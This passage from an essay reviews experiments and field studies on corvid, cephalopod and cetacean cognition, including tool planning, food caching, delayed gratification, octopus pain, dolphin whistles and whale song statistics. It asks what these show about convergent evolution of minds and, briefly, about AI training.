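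If Lind's explanation is right, it undermines both the claim about planning and the argument from convergence. Associative learning is widespread among animals, and the common ancestor of birds and mammals probably had it. Ravens and apes might then pass the spoon test because both inherited associative learning, which would be homology rather than convergence.

*New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use* (Boeckle, Schiestl and colleagues, 2020) describes a harder test, designed partly in response to an experiment with children. The children saw a problem and then chose between two valuable objects, only one of which would solve it. Those under five chose at random, although they could remember the problem. The crow team, which included researchers who disagreed about whether animals plan, registered its methods in advance.

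They first taught the crows to use three tools with three devices: a stick to get meat out of a tube, a stone to collapse a platform and a hook to work a food dispenser. The crows then learned a fixed sequence with the tube. A crow saw the baited device for one minute and moved to another compartment. Five minutes later it could take one of five objects from a tray: the stick, the stone, the hook, a ball or a small piece of apple. Ten minutes after that it could return to the device. In some training trials the tube held only apple while the tray offered meat, so the best choice was to take the meat.

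In the test itself, the crows saw either the platform or the dispenser, neither of which had appeared in this sequence before. The right choice was now the stone or the hook. If the crows just took the object with the best record of reward in the sequence, they would choose the stick and fail.

Nine crows started the training. Three did not learn to match tools to devices and two did not master the sequence, so only four took the test. They chose correctly in nine, seven, seven and three trials out of ten. A crow picking at random from five objects would get seven or more right less than once in a thousand tests. But the crows ignored the ball and the apple throughout, so they may have been choosing among only three tools. Guessing among three would produce a score of seven or more about 2% of the time, so luck is still an unlikely explanation for the three highest scores.

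These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that the crows took whichever object had brought the best rewards, but a more specific association could still explain them. The crows already knew that the stone went with the platform, so seeing the platform might have made the stone more attractive for the next few minutes, without the crows expecting to return to the device. Boeckle and colleagues think an associative explanation is unlikely because of the delays, but they admit that they cannot rule it out. They suggest a good test, which is to remove or destroy the device while the crow watches. A crow that plans should then take the apple, while one that only links platforms with stones should still take the stone.

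The tools used in these experiments are evidence against a narrow instinct. Nobody has seen wild New Caledonian crows use stones as tools, and the population that these birds came from does not use hooks. But young crows of this species develop stick tools in captivity without anyone to copy, so they seem to inherit some disposition to handle objects in useful ways. Tool use in the wild is rare among corvids. Miller and colleagues count only two habitual tool users, the New Caledonian crow and the Hawaiian crow, which survives almost entirely in captivity. Rooks do not use tools in the wild but have used and modified them in the laboratory, which is better evidence of a flexible ability than tool use by a habitual tool user would be.

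### Hiding food from thieves

Corvids hide food and other birds steal it, so researchers can use food-hiding to test corvids on a problem they face in the wild. In an experiment Emery and Clayton published in 2001, scrub-jays hid food either alone or while another jay watched, and later recovered it in private. Jays that had been watched often moved the food to new places, but only if they had stolen from other birds before. Emery and Clayton took this to mean that a jay could use its own experience of stealing to predict what another jay might do. In later experiments by Clayton's group, jays also kept track of which bird had watched them hide which food.

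One less demanding explanation is that a jay learns that food disappears more often when another bird is around, without any idea of what that bird saw or intends. Another is that jays move food because stress increases their urge to hide things. In 2012 Elske van der Vaart and colleagues built a simulated jay that worked this second way, and it reproduced much of the real birds' behaviour without representing another mind. James Thom and Clayton tested the model's central assumption in 2013. Their jays again preferred to move food that another bird had watched them hide, but stress did not make them hide more. This is strong evidence against the stress explanation, but it doesn't rule out the learning one.

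Thomas Bugnyar, Stephan Reber and Cameron Buckner (2016) let ravens learn to look through a peephole into the next room. They later played raven calls from that room while the birds were hiding food. The ravens guarded their food as if another raven could see them, but only when the peephole was open. No other bird was visible, so they could not have been reacting to its posture or gaze. They may have drawn on their own experience of seeing through the hole, which would require a basic grasp of what another bird can see, but not the full human understanding of beliefs and intentions.

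Miller and colleagues think that studies of young birds could help separate these explanations. If ravens protect their food only after repeated thefts, learning from losses is probably important. If they start protecting it when they start following another's gaze around a barrier, it is more plausible that they understand what others can see. Young ravens do begin to hide food behind barriers at about the age when they begin to follow gaze around barriers, but few studies have followed the same birds closely enough to settle the question.

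### The magpie mirror test

Helmut Prior, Ariane Schwarz and Onur Güntürkün (2008) concluded that magpies can recognise themselves in a mirror, an ability that most animals had failed to show, but this famous result has held up badly. They put coloured stickers on the throats of five magpies, where the birds could see them only in a mirror. Some of the magpies tried to remove the stickers when they had a mirror, and did so much less when they had none or when the sticker was black like their feathers.

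Manuel Soler and colleagues repeated the experiment with other magpies and in 2020 reported no evidence of self-recognition. In an earlier study, they had put stickers on nine jackdaws. The birds went for the stickers about as often in front of plain cardboard as in front of a mirror, which suggests that they could feel the stickers. Touch may not explain the original result, because Prior's magpies should have been able to feel black stickers too. But a positive result from a few birds, followed by a failed replication, is not a sound basis for counting self-recognition among the abilities that corvids share with apes.

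### Why equal scores do not show equal mechanisms

Pika and colleagues warn that the similar scores of ravens and apes may not come from similar mental processes. A skill such as drawing another animal's attention to an object may involve learning, memory and empathy, and different species may rely on these to different degrees. Seed and colleagues had drawn the same distinction in 2009, when they thought that corvids and apes solved problems with similar speed and flexibility but that researchers knew far less about the mental representations the animals used.

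We can often learn more about how a mind works from its mistakes than from its successes. Two pupils may both know that 7 × 8 is 56, but if one adds up sevens and the other has memorised the table, they will make different errors on harder sums. If an experimenter repeatedly hides food in place A and then moves it to place B in full view, many corvids and primates keep searching in A. Miller and colleagues report that primates, corvids and parrots all make this well-known "A-not-B" error at some stage, while dogs and cats do not.

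The same mistake can have different causes, so a shared error does not prove that corvid and primate minds are organised alike. Psychologists often explain this error as a failure to suppress a habit. In one experiment, all 14 New Caledonian crows failed the test. The researchers then trained one group to follow food in a human hand and another to hold back a habitual response. Only the first group improved, which suggests that the crows had probably failed because they lost track of the hand.

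In experiments with magic tricks, Eurasian jays, like people, failed to notice food passing very quickly from one hand to the other. But the jays did not fall for the French drop, in which a magician pretends to pass an object between hands and secretly keeps it. People fall for this trick because they expect hands to grasp things in certain ways. The jays did not seem to share these expectations, even though people had fed them by hand for years. A test that recorded only whether jays could find food in a hand would not have revealed this difference.

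Corvids and primates also develop some abilities in the same order. Young animals first learn to find a partly hidden object, then a fully hidden one, and finally one that has moved while out of sight. Ravens can find fully hidden objects at about 54 days and pass some of the hardest tests at about 110 days, which may be why Pika and colleagues saw no improvement after four months. Human infants usually start searching for fully hidden objects at 8 to 12 months. The shared order is weak evidence of a shared mechanism, because each test adds a difficulty to the one before, so almost any learner would pass them in that order.

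### Did researchers build the convergence into their tests?

Barton and Barrett question whether tests like these can show that minds have converged. They note that researchers call crows "feathered apes" but never ask whether apes are wingless crows. They trace the usual list of abilities, such as planning and self-control, to psychologists' attempts to describe human thought and reproduce it in computers.

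They also argue that researchers cannot separate cognition from the senses and movements of a particular body. Human infants, for example, sometimes fail the A-not-B test when sitting but pass it when standing or when an experimenter puts weights on their arms. They say posture should make no difference if the test measures a stable idea of an object stored in the brain. In another experiment, three species of monkey differed in how well they followed sleight of hand, depending on whether their own thumbs could make similar movements. On this view, the body is part of how an animal thinks, so a crow and an ape could not have the same cognitive process in different bodies.

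Barton and Barrett accept that behaviour converges. Many animals have to put together long sequences of actions to get food, and some have independently become good at it. Barton and Barrett expect the mental processes behind these sequences to differ between lineages, and they think researchers should study the differences as closely as the similarities.

In their review, Miller, Clayton and colleagues defend comparative tests but agree that researchers should not treat the brain and body as separate. They suggest that animals with different bodies may show similar abilities through different movements, and that an animal may fail a test because the task does not suit its body. The evidence from infants also supports this reading. Infants under five months old, who are too young to pass the usual search tests, look longer when a hidden object seems to have vanished. They may know where the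 object is before they can control a reach for it. In a similar test that did not require the birds to reach or use tools, nine-month-old jays looked longer when a tool appeared to move an object without touching it.

The charge of bias is strongest against claims that corvid minds are like ape minds overall. Taking tests from human psychology limits which abilities researchers look for, but it does not guarantee that an animal will pass. The parrots failed the same set of tests that the ravens mostly passed, and the ravens did poorly on the spatial tests. Passing a test is therefore evidence of a particular ability, but much weaker evidence that corvid minds are apelike in general, because researchers have paid less attention to abilities that corvids have and apes lack. Clark's nutcrackers, for example, can remember about 10,000 places where they hid food. Humans might do badly on tests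 built around abilities like this.

We also learn little about the birds' motives from these experiments, since nearly all of them use food to get the birds to take part. Ravens form lasting pairs and console companions after fights, but we can't infer from a bird's score on a cup-swapping task what it cares about beyond the reward.

### How much evidence there is about corvids as a family

Even the claim about capacities depends on a small part of the corvid family. Miller and colleagues found 47 papers published between 2005 and 2025 that reported experiments or observations on how corvid cognition develops. These covered 16 of the 139 known species, and 45% were about the common raven. The median study had 12 birds, and most studies took place in captivity. Only six papers tested whether individual birds performed consistently over time or in different situations. There is more research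 on adult corvids, but the samples are often just as small.

Direct comparisons between birds and primates are also scarce. Miller, Boeckle and colleagues (2019), in *Self-control in crows, parrots and nonhuman primates*, reviewed experiments on whether animals will give up an immediate reward for a better one later. Planning may depend on this ability, since a crow that always takes the immediate reward will not save a tool to get a better one later. They found many studies of primates but few of corvids or parrots, and the tasks often differed.

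Corvid species given the same task have not always behaved alike. In a later experiment on self-control, New Caledonian crows waited for the better food whether or not another bird was present, but Eurasian jays changed their choice between the immediate and the delayed food when a competitor was nearby. The two species may have equal self-control and differ only in how likely they think a rival is to take the food, or in how much they mind losing it.

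## Experiments with octopuses and cuttlefish

Crows and apes are both vertebrates, so some similarities between their minds may come from a common ancestor that already had a brain. Octopuses, cuttlefish and squid are molluscs, like snails and clams. The neuroscientist Patton (2008) writes in *One World* that animals had branched into about 35 phyla by roughly 520 million years ago. The last common ancestor of octopuses and humans lived before that and had at most a very simple nervous system.

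Cephalopods are the best animal evidence that complex minds can evolve independently. Memory is a good example. According to Patton, the common ancestor of fishes and land vertebrates may already have had something like a hippocampus, a brain structure that mammals use to remember places and events. Jays and apes may therefore remember where they found food partly because both inherited such a structure, whereas cuttlefish have no hippocampus.

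Even so, cephalopod and vertebrate intelligence did not evolve entirely independently. Both groups inherited neurons from their common ancestor, and perhaps also associative learning, which may be enough to pass some of the tests below.

### Waiting for a better meal

*Cuttlefish exert self-control in a delay of gratification task* (Schnell, Boeckle and colleagues, 2021) adapted the Stanford marshmallow experiment, in which children can eat one marshmallow now or wait and get two. Each of six cuttlefish faced two transparent chambers, one holding a piece of king prawn and the other a live grass shrimp, which they preferred. The animals had learned that a circle on a chamber's door meant it would open at once, a triangle that it would open after a delay, and a square that it would stay shut (ScienceAlert, *Cephalopods passed a cognitive test designed for human children*). The prawn was available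 immediately and the shrimp only after a delay, which started at 10 seconds and rose in steps of 10. If a cuttlefish went for the prawn, the experimenters took the shrimp away.

All six cuttlefish waited for the shrimp, and their longest waits ranged from 50 to 130 seconds. They did not wait when the shrimp was behind a square, so seeing a shrimp was not enough to make them delay eating the prawn. In The Conversation's *Clever cuttlefish show advanced self control like chimps and crows*, Schnell notes that rats, chickens and pigeons can wait only a few seconds for better food, while primates and clever birds can wait up to several minutes. The most patient cuttlefish were therefore comparable to some of those birds and primates, but the least patient gave up within a minute. Two more cuttlefish refused to take part, according to the University of Cambridge's *Cuttlefish show their intelligence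 by snubbing sub standard snacks*, so the six may not have been typical.

Schnell suggests that cuttlefish evolved self-control because of how they hunt. They spend long periods motionless in camouflage and come out briefly to feed, so an animal that waits for better prey can eat well with less exposure to predators. But because cuttlefish normally stay still, waiting two minutes may take less restraint for them than for a crow. The triangle may also have become attractive because shrimp had followed it in training. The experiment is good evidence that cuttlefish can act to get a delayed reward, though they may have done so without imagining it.

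In a second task, the cuttlefish learned that one of two coloured markers led to food, and then the experimenters switched which one did. Cuttlefish that learned faster had also waited longer for the shrimp. Schnell calls this the first link between self-control and learning found outside primates, but it needs to be tested in a larger sample. With six animals, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to pass the usual 0.05 significance threshold, and one unusual animal could create or hide the correlation.

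### Remembering what, where and when

Cuttlefish can also use information about what they ate, where they ate it and how long ago. *Evidence of episodic-like memory in cuttlefish* (Jozet-Alves, Bertin and Clayton, 2013) first reported this. Researchers call such memory "episodic-like" because they cannot tell whether the animal consciously relives the event, as people do.

Schnell, Clayton and colleagues (2021), in *Episodic-like memory is preserved with age in cuttlefish*, tested six cuttlefish aged 10 months and six aged 22 months, which is close to the end of their lives. The animals first learned that prawn became available again one hour after a meal and shrimp after three hours. On each test day, the experimenters put two identical markers in new places, one for each food. Each cuttlefish ate, then chose a marker one or three hours later. The correct choice after one hour was the place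 where prawn had been that morning, and after three hours it was the place where shrimp had been. The experimenters added the food only after the animal had chosen, so it could not choose by sight or smell.

All twelve cuttlefish reached the standard of eight correct choices in ten consecutive trials. This is a lenient standard for any one animal, because a cuttlefish choosing at random would get at least eight out of ten about 5% of the time and would eventually succeed with enough trials. A cuttlefish might also tell one hour from three by how hungry it felt, without remembering when it had eaten, but it would still have to remember which food had been where that day.

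*Episodic like memory in a simulation of cuttlefish behavior* (2025), a preprint, reproduced the cuttlefish's behaviour with a simple model. This threatens the original interpretation less than Lind's simulation threatened the claim that ravens plan, because the model is itself a model of episodic memory. But it suggests that the ability may not need complex mechanisms. Rats and zebrafish have also passed tests of this kind, while two studies of great apes produced conflicting results. Memory for what, where and when may therefore have evolved independently in cuttlefish without being a sign of unusual intelligence.

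Cuttlefish can also remember how they learned about something. *Cuttlefish retrieve whether they smelt or saw a previously encountered item* describes nine cuttlefish that learned to approach one panel if they had seen a crab and another if they had only smelt one. All nine chose correctly an hour after encountering a crab, and eight did so after three hours. The panel task itself was hard to learn, taking an average of 56 training trials.

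The effect of age suggests that cuttlefish memory works differently from ours. Human episodic memory declines steadily through adulthood, and the one comparable study in mice found a decline too. The old cuttlefish did as well as the young ones and reached the standard in fewer days, though these comparisons are tentative because each group had only six animals. Age does affect cuttlefish memory in some ways. In other experiments, old cuttlefish learned a task normally but had forgotten it a day later. If the comparisons between old and young hold up, mammals and cuttlefish have a similar capacity that is organised differently.

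### How octopuses learn

Octopuses can open jars, but this is weak evidence of insight. Amodio, Boeckle and colleagues argue in *Grow Smart and Die Young* (2019) that trial and error cannot explain how octopuses get at food in jars and boxes. But the researchers who ran one of the jar experiments they cite thought trial and error, or a simple association, was the likely explanation. Their octopuses made fewer failed attacks and got faster with practice.

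Octopuses may also be able to learn by watching each other. In *Observational Learning in Octopus vulgaris*, Fiorito and Scotto (1992) trained some octopuses to choose between a red ball and a white one, rewarding right choices with a piece of fish and punishing wrong ones with a mild electric shock. Untrained octopuses watched them through glass. When later tested alone, the observers consistently chose the colour they had seen the trained animal choose, whether red or white. They learned faster than the trained animals had, and they still chose correctly five days later without further training.

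Watching must have affected the observers' choices, but it is not clear how. Critics argued in *Science* that the cause might be stimulus enhancement, in which seeing another animal handle an object makes that object more noticeable or attractive (recounted in Boal, 1996). An octopus could then go to the red ball without having learned that choosing red brings food. It would help to let observers watch an octopus get a shock from the red ball. If they then avoided red, they would have learned about the outcome, because attraction to the object alone would still draw them to it.

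Octopuses do less well on reversal learning, in which the rewarded choice keeps switching. In *Reversal of a Spatial Discrimination Task in the Common Octopus (Octopus vulgaris)*, octopuses coped with up to 13 switches between two places. Some improved, but they still made 20 to 30 errors per switch, and the best result was seven errors. Cockroaches choosing between smells have adjusted to a switch after a single trial, and cuttlefish have reached one or two errors. The methods differed too much for a fair ranking, and these results don't show that cockroaches are more intelligent than octopuses.

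Octopuses seemed better at this task in earlier experiments, but *Reconsideration of Serial Visual Reversal Learning in Octopus (Octopus vulgaris)* (Bublitz, Weinhold and colleagues, 2017) identified flaws in those experiments' methods. Some researchers had trained the animals on the new answer after each switch, and others might have accidentally revealed it.

### Pain and relief

Nearly all these experiments use food as a reward, so they reveal little about what cephalopods want besides food. *Behavioral and neurophysiological evidence suggests affective pain experience in octopus* (Crook, 2021) tested whether an injury causes a lasting bad state that an octopus will try to escape. Many animals pull away from harm by reflex, which alone is not evidence of such a state.

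Crook let pygmy octopuses explore a tank with a spotted chamber and a striped one, and noted which each animal preferred. The next day she injected eight of them with dilute acetic acid and seven with salt water, under the skin of one arm, and confined each to its preferred chamber for 20 minutes. When they could choose freely again several hours later, the octopuses given acid avoided the chamber they had preferred, while those given salt water showed no significant change.

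In a second experiment, Crook injected octopuses with acid, gave them a local anaesthetic, and then put them in the chamber they liked less. They later preferred that chamber. Octopuses that received the anaesthetic without the acid did not develop this preference, so the anaesthetic was probably attractive only because it relieved something the acid caused. Octopuses injected with acid also groomed the injection site with their beaks for the whole 20 minutes and removed a small piece of skin.

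A simple reflex cannot explain why an octopus avoids a place hours later. In Scientific American's *Octopus ‘Teachers’ Demonstrate They Feel Emotional Pain*, Crook said that this choice takes "a lot of conscious processing", but the experiment doesn't show this, because an animal might learn to avoid a place through a lasting signal of damage that it does not consciously feel. The same doubt applies to mammals that pass this test.

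The result is still some of the best evidence that a motive has converged. McShea thought that wants were much less likely to converge than reasoning, but nearly any animal benefits from avoiding injury. Bostrom expected even aliens to care about avoiding injury if they had evolved. But part of the similarity may be inherited from a common ancestor, since simple animals also respond to injury.

Other octopus preferences are harder to predict. *The Case for Octopus Consciousness* describes a study in which octopuses chose crabs over clams by four to one, although crabs took more energy to eat and yielded less. The preference may have some other benefit, because octopuses eat more and gain more weight when crab is available.

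### Abilities that researchers have not shown

The evidence for cephalopod intelligence has large gaps, mostly because of a lack of tests. Only one ability in the table has clearly failed to appear in an experiment.

| Ability reported in corvids or apes | Evidence in cephalopods |
|---|---|
| Choosing a tool now for a later problem | No controlled test as of 2019 |
| Working out what another animal can see or knows | No controlled test as of 2019 |
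| Keeping track of hidden objects | Schnell was still calling for tests in 2021 |
| Telling familiar individuals from strangers | A 1996 experiment found no sign of it in laboratory-reared cuttlefish |
| Learning by watching others | Positive result in octopuses, but researchers dispute what they learned |

Octopuses and cuttlefish show hints of planning. Veined octopuses carry pairs of coconut shells across the seabed and later shelter inside them, although carrying the shells makes the octopuses more conspicuous. Amodio and colleagues point out that an octopus might carry shells just because shells had protected it before. In *Cuttlefish show flexible and future-dependent foraging cognition*, cuttlefish ate fewer crabs by day when they could rely on getting shrimp at night. They may have expected the shrimp, or their appetite may have adjusted to a regular schedule. Neither case is as demanding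 as the test with three tools that New Caledonian crows passed.

The behaviour of male mourning cuttlefish suggests that they have some grasp of what others see. A male can show courtship colours to a female on one side of his body and female colours to a rival on the other. He does this only when there is one female and one rival, perhaps because a second rival might see through the disguise. A fixed rule could produce the same behaviour, so an experiment like the peephole one with ravens would be a better test.

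### Large brains in short lives

Many biologists explain intelligence in apes, dolphins, elephants and clever birds by social life, difficult foraging, or both. These animals also live long, which gives them more time to benefit from a large brain that uses a lot of energy and develops slowly. Amodio and colleagues point out that cephalopods do not fit this pattern. They typically live for six months to two years, while corvids live for more than 15 years and apes for more than 40. They give their young no parental care, and they mostly live alone or in anonymous schools. These differences raise the question of why cephalopods evolved large brains.

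The answer proposed by Amodio and colleagues starts with the shell. About 530 million years ago, the shell of some snail-like molluscs changed from armour into a device for floating. Arms and a centralised brain seem to have appeared at about the same stage, judging by the nautilus, the only living cephalopod that still has an external shell. Around 275 million years ago, the shell became internal in the ancestors of cuttlefish and squid and disappeared in those of octopuses.

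Losing their external shells let cephalopods live and hunt in many more places, where they had to find scattered prey and get it out of crevices and shells. It also made them much easier to eat. An animal that will probably die soon does best if it breeds early and puts all its energy into breeding, so predators kept cephalopod lives short. Predators also favoured flexible defences. Young cuttlefish, for example, display false eyespots to predators that hunt by sight but flee from those that hunt by smell.

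This account's explanation of short lives is well supported. Nautiluses, which kept their shells, live for up to 20 years and breed several times. In the deep sea, where predators are scarce, one octopus brooded its eggs for more than 50 months. The explanation of intelligence is more speculative. High mortality leaves an animal less time to use what it learns, so the theory works only if a large brain brings benefits quickly. Better camouflage and hunting might be such benefits, but most of the evidence comes from a single branch of the animal kingdom.

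Sea slugs are the obvious counterexample, since several groups of them also lost their shells and evolved short lives, but became toxic or camouflaged without evolving large brains. Amodio and colleagues reply that cephalopods already had fairly complex brains to build on when they lost their shells, while sea slugs had to find defences that needed less thought. This is plausible, but it means the outcome depended on the brains these animals already had. Comparing cephalopod populations that face different numbers of predators, as Amodio and colleagues suggest, would help.

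### Similar abilities under different pressures

Cephalopods are a problem for the simplest version of the reply that animals became alike because they faced the same selection pressures. If convergence required identical pressures, we would not expect a short-lived animal without lasting social bonds to show self-control at all like a crow's. A long life and lasting bonds cannot be necessary for the abilities that cuttlefish have shown, even if Amodio and colleagues are wrong about the shell.

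Octopuses, crows and apes all have to find varied food that is hard to get at, and all of them can be killed. The cephalopod evidence is still compatible with the narrower view that these pressures produced intelligence and that AI training lacks them. Social life may also be necessary for some abilities and not others. The cephalopod evidence is strongest for waiting and remembering, and weakest for understanding other minds, where we would expect social animals to have an advantage.

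The sea slugs also suggest that even if AI training put systems under pressures much like those on animals, the result could depend on what the systems were like to begin with.

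## Field studies of whales and dolphins, and of what intelligent animals care about

Field studies can reveal motives that experiments with food rewards miss, because researchers can watch whom an animal follows, helps or attacks when nobody is rewarding it. Some of the longest field studies are of cetaceans (whales, dolphins and porpoises).

In *Convergence of complex cognitive abilities in cetaceans and primates* (2002), the neuroscientist Lori Marino argued that the two groups evolved complex minds separately. She pointed to similarities in their social behaviour, understanding of artificial languages and self-recognition, which she found striking because the animals live in very different environments and have very differently organised brains.

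Whales and dolphins are a weaker case of independently evolved intelligence than crows or octopuses. Osvath, Kabadayi and Jacobs (2014), in *Independent Evolution of Similar Complex Cognitive Skills*, date the last common ancestor of dolphins and apes to about 94 million years ago, far more recently than that of birds and mammals. The ancestor of dolphins and apes was already a mammal, with a mammal's brain, and presumably fed its young milk. Some of what dolphins and apes share was therefore inherited from that ancestor, and some may have evolved in parallel from the same inherited parts.

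The evidence for two of Marino's three similarities comes from captive animals. Louis Herman and colleagues taught dolphins in Hawaii to obey strings of gestures or sounds in which order mattered, so the dolphins had to tell "take the hoop to the pipe" from "take the pipe to the hoop". The best-known captive experiment is the mirror test in *Mirror self-recognition in the bottlenose dolphin* (Reiss and Marino, 2001). Reiss and Marino marked two dolphins on parts of the body they could see only in a reflection, and both used the mirror to look at the marks. They tested only two animals, and the similar result in magpies did not hold up when someone tried to repeat it.

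Not everyone accepts that cetaceans are unusually intelligent. *Is Dolphin Cognition Special?* (Güntürkün, 2014) discusses a long critique by Paul Manger, who reinterpreted the behavioural evidence. Manger had earlier proposed that cetacean brains grew large to produce heat in cold water. Field evidence matters partly because it does not depend on a few trained animals.

### Whistles and alliances

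Each bottlenose dolphin develops a signature whistle, a pattern of rising and falling pitch that differs from those of its companions. Vincent Janik, Laela Sayigh and Randall Wells (2006) tested whether dolphins recognise each other by this pattern or only by voice, as many animals do. They made electronic copies of whistles that kept the pattern but removed the caller's voice, and played them to 14 wild dolphins briefly held in Florida. The dolphins tended to turn towards the loudspeaker more for the whistle of a close relative than for that of another dolphin they knew, so they must be able to identify the caller from the pattern alone.

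Stephanie King and Janik (2013) played wild dolphins off Scotland copies of their own signature whistles. The dolphins often whistled back, but they rarely responded that way to other whistles. A signature whistle therefore works somewhat like a name, although there is no good evidence that wild dolphins use similar labels for anything besides each other. Learned names probably arose independently in dolphins and humans, because researchers have not found them in the other great apes or in hippos, the closest living relatives of cetaceans.

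Male dolphins in Shark Bay, Western Australia, cooperate on three levels. Richard Connor and colleagues, who have studied them since the 1980s, found that two or three males work together to keep a female with them, sometimes for weeks. Each pair or trio belongs to a larger alliance of up to 14 males, who help each other take females from rivals and defend the ones they have. Some of these alliances also help one another. In a 2022 analysis of 121 males, those with stronger ties to other alliances spent more time with females.

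King, Connor and colleagues (2021) used drones to film how these males reacted to recorded whistles. The males responded strongly to every member of their larger alliance, including members they seldom spent time with, and more weakly to other males they knew. They seem to treat the alliance as a team defined by past cooperation. Associative learning might also explain the responses, if each ally's whistle has become linked with help in earlier fights. Chimpanzees and humans also form coalitions against rivals, but the small, shrewlike common ancestor of dolphins and primates probably did not. Alliances are therefore a better example of social convergence than behavior between mothers and young.

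These findings come from a few sites where researchers have returned for decades and can recognise individuals. Dolphins spend most of their time below the surface, and observers mostly see what happens near the boat. Researchers also cannot move a male to another alliance to see what changes. They know that well-connected males spend more time with females, but they cannot be certain that the connections are the reason.

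### Sperm whale codas

Sperm whales communicate with codas, short bursts of clicks that usually last less than two seconds. Researchers had sorted the codas of Caribbean sperm whales into 21 types. Sharma, Gero and colleagues (2024), in *Contextual and combinatorial structure in sperm whale vocalisations*, analysed 8,719 codas from one clan off Dominica, recorded between 2005 and 2018 from at least 60 whales, and found that a few features combine to produce these types and many more:

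- **Rhythm** is the relative spacing of the clicks. There are 18 rhythms.
- **Tempo** is the overall length of the coda, which clusters around five values.
- **Rubato** is a gradual lengthening or shortening over successive codas.
- **Ornamentation** is an extra click at the end, which about 4% of codas have.

Successive codas by the same whale differed in length by 0.05 seconds on average, compared with 0.08 seconds for random pairs of the same type, so rubato is not random variation. Whales also matched each other's coda lengths, which differed by 0.099 seconds when two whales' codas overlapped and by 0.129 seconds for pairs of the same type that did not overlap. Ornaments were more common at the beginnings and ends of a whale's sequences, and the other whale was more likely to start, pause or stop calling after an ornamented coda. Whales therefore seem to hear both rubato and ornaments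 and adjust to them.

A signal with *n* equally likely forms carries log₂ *n* bits, so 21 coda types could carry about 4.4 bits per coda. If rubato has three forms (longer, shorter or steady) and an ornament is either present or absent, then 18 rhythms and 5 tempos give 18 × 5 × 3 × 2 = 540 possible combinations, or about 9.1 bits. Sharma and colleagues likewise estimate that the capacity could be up to twice what researchers had thought. The whales frequently use at least 143 of these combinations, though not all 540.

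This capacity is an upper limit on what the whales could be communicating, because signals can differ without differing in meaning, as the settings of a combination lock do. Sharma and colleagues call their inventory a "phonetic alphabet", which suggests more than they found. Changing a letter can turn one word into another, but nobody knows whether changing a coda's tempo alters its meaning. The researchers did not study meaning or run playback experiments like those that showed what dolphins recognise in a whistle. *Vowel- and Diphthong-Like Spectral Patterns in Sperm Whale Codas* reports that codas also differ in sound quality, largely independently of their timing. That would increase the number of possible signals, but would not tell us what any of them means.

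### Zipf's law in humpback song

The claim that whale song resembles language rests on statistics. In most languages, the second most common word occurs about half as often as the most common one, the third about a third as often, and so on. This is Zipf's law:

*frequency of a word = frequency of the most common word ÷ rank*

If the most common word in a book occurs 1,200 times, the law predicts 600 occurrences for the second word, 400 for the third, 300 for the fourth and 12 for the hundredth. A graph of frequency against rank is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic.

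In *Whale song shows language-like statistical structure* (2025), Arnon, Kirby and colleagues looked for this pattern in eight years of humpback recordings from New Caledonia. Only male humpbacks sing, and they learn their songs from each other. Most males in a population sing the same song. It changes gradually, and occasionally they all replace it with one from a neighbouring population.

Nobody knows what counts as a word in whale song, so Arnon and colleagues borrowed a method that human infants use to find words in speech. In the phrase "happy baby", the syllable "hap" is very often followed by "py", but many different syllables can follow "py". An infant can treat this drop in predictability as a sign that a word has ended. The researchers estimated how likely each sound in the song was to follow the one before it, and cut the song wherever this probability was less than half the previous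 one.

The pieces closely followed Zipf's law, with a straight line accounting for 93% of the variation on a logarithmic graph. More common pieces also tended to be shorter, as common words do.

Kirby told National Geographic's *What the science of baby-speak can tell us about whale songs* that he used to wake up at night worrying that the method itself had created the pattern. To test this, the researchers shuffled the sounds within each song 1,000 times and cut up the results in the same way. In another 1,000 versions, they kept the sounds in order but shifted all the cuts along by a random distance. None of the shuffled versions fitted the law nearly as well as the real songs, and the shifted versions also did significantly worse. Looser and stricter rules for making cuts gave similar results. The pattern is therefore probably a real feature of the order of the sounds, although it is not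 clear whether the whales hear these pieces as units.

None of this is evidence that humpback song has meaning. If you cut a novel into separate words and shuffle them, every word still occurs as often as before, so the text fits Zipf's law just as well but no longer tells a story. Music also fits the law, as Arnon and colleagues point out, and its notes do not refer to anything. The team does not claim that humpback song has meaning in the way sentences do, and one member, Ellen Garland, said "Whale song is not a language" in Scientific American's *Whale Songs Obey Basic Rules of Human Languages*.

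Even random typing can produce something similar. Suppose someone types on a keyboard with only the letters *a* and *b* and a space bar, hitting the three keys equally often but never typing two spaces in a row. In 5,400 words, *a* and *b* would each occur as whole words about 900 times, each of the four two-letter words about 300 times, and each of the eight three-letter words about 100 times. The result is a few very common short words and many rare longer ones.

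Ferrer-i-Cancho and Elvevåg (2010), in *Random Texts Do Not Exhibit the Real Zipf's Law-Like Rank Distribution*, compared random texts with ten English books. Word frequencies fall smoothly in the books but in steps in the random texts, because random words of the same length are about equally common. Random typing is therefore a poor explanation of Zipf's law in language, but since it roughly reproduces the curve, a rough match proves little. Piantadosi (2014), in *Zipf's word frequency law in natural language*, reviewed the proposed explanations and concluded that none accounts for all the facts and that choosing between them will take evidence other than the law itself.

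Arnon and colleagues favour an explanation based on learning. People find made-up languages easier to learn when word frequencies follow Zipf's law, and such languages move closer to the law as one group of learners teaches the next. Any signal that animals pass on by learning might change in the same way. If so, whales and humans converged because both have to learn long sequences from others, and their different habitats would not matter. The researchers' method has since been used to find the same pattern in finch song, as their explanation predicts. But explanations that do not involve cultural transmission are also possible, according to Scientific American's *Birdsong follows a fundamental law of human language*.

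### Care that dolphins inherited and care that they did not

All mammal mothers nurse their young, and whales and people probably both inherited a strong attachment to their offspring from early mammals rather than evolving it separately. A bottlenose dolphin nurses her calf for several years. In 2018 a killer whale off the Pacific coast of North America carried her dead calf for 17 days, and many people saw grief like their own. Monkey and ape mothers also sometimes carry dead infants.

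Humans and several species of toothed whale inherited a tendency to care for their offspring, and seem to have separately extended it to their grandchildren. Females in these species live for many years after they stop breeding. Their common ancestor surely did not, since few other mammals do. Stuart Nattrass and colleagues (2019) found that killer whale calves were more likely to die in the two years after their grandmother's death, especially if she had stopped breeding. This is probably because older females lead their groups to salmon and share their catch.

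Dolphins can also be violent toward each other. Males in an alliance often hold on to a female by force. They chase, hit and bite her if she tries to leave, and they make a popping sound that brings her back. Adults sometimes kill calves. Ian Patterson and colleagues examined eight young bottlenose dolphin calves from the coast of north-east Scotland and reported in 1998 that other bottlenose dolphins had killed five of them.

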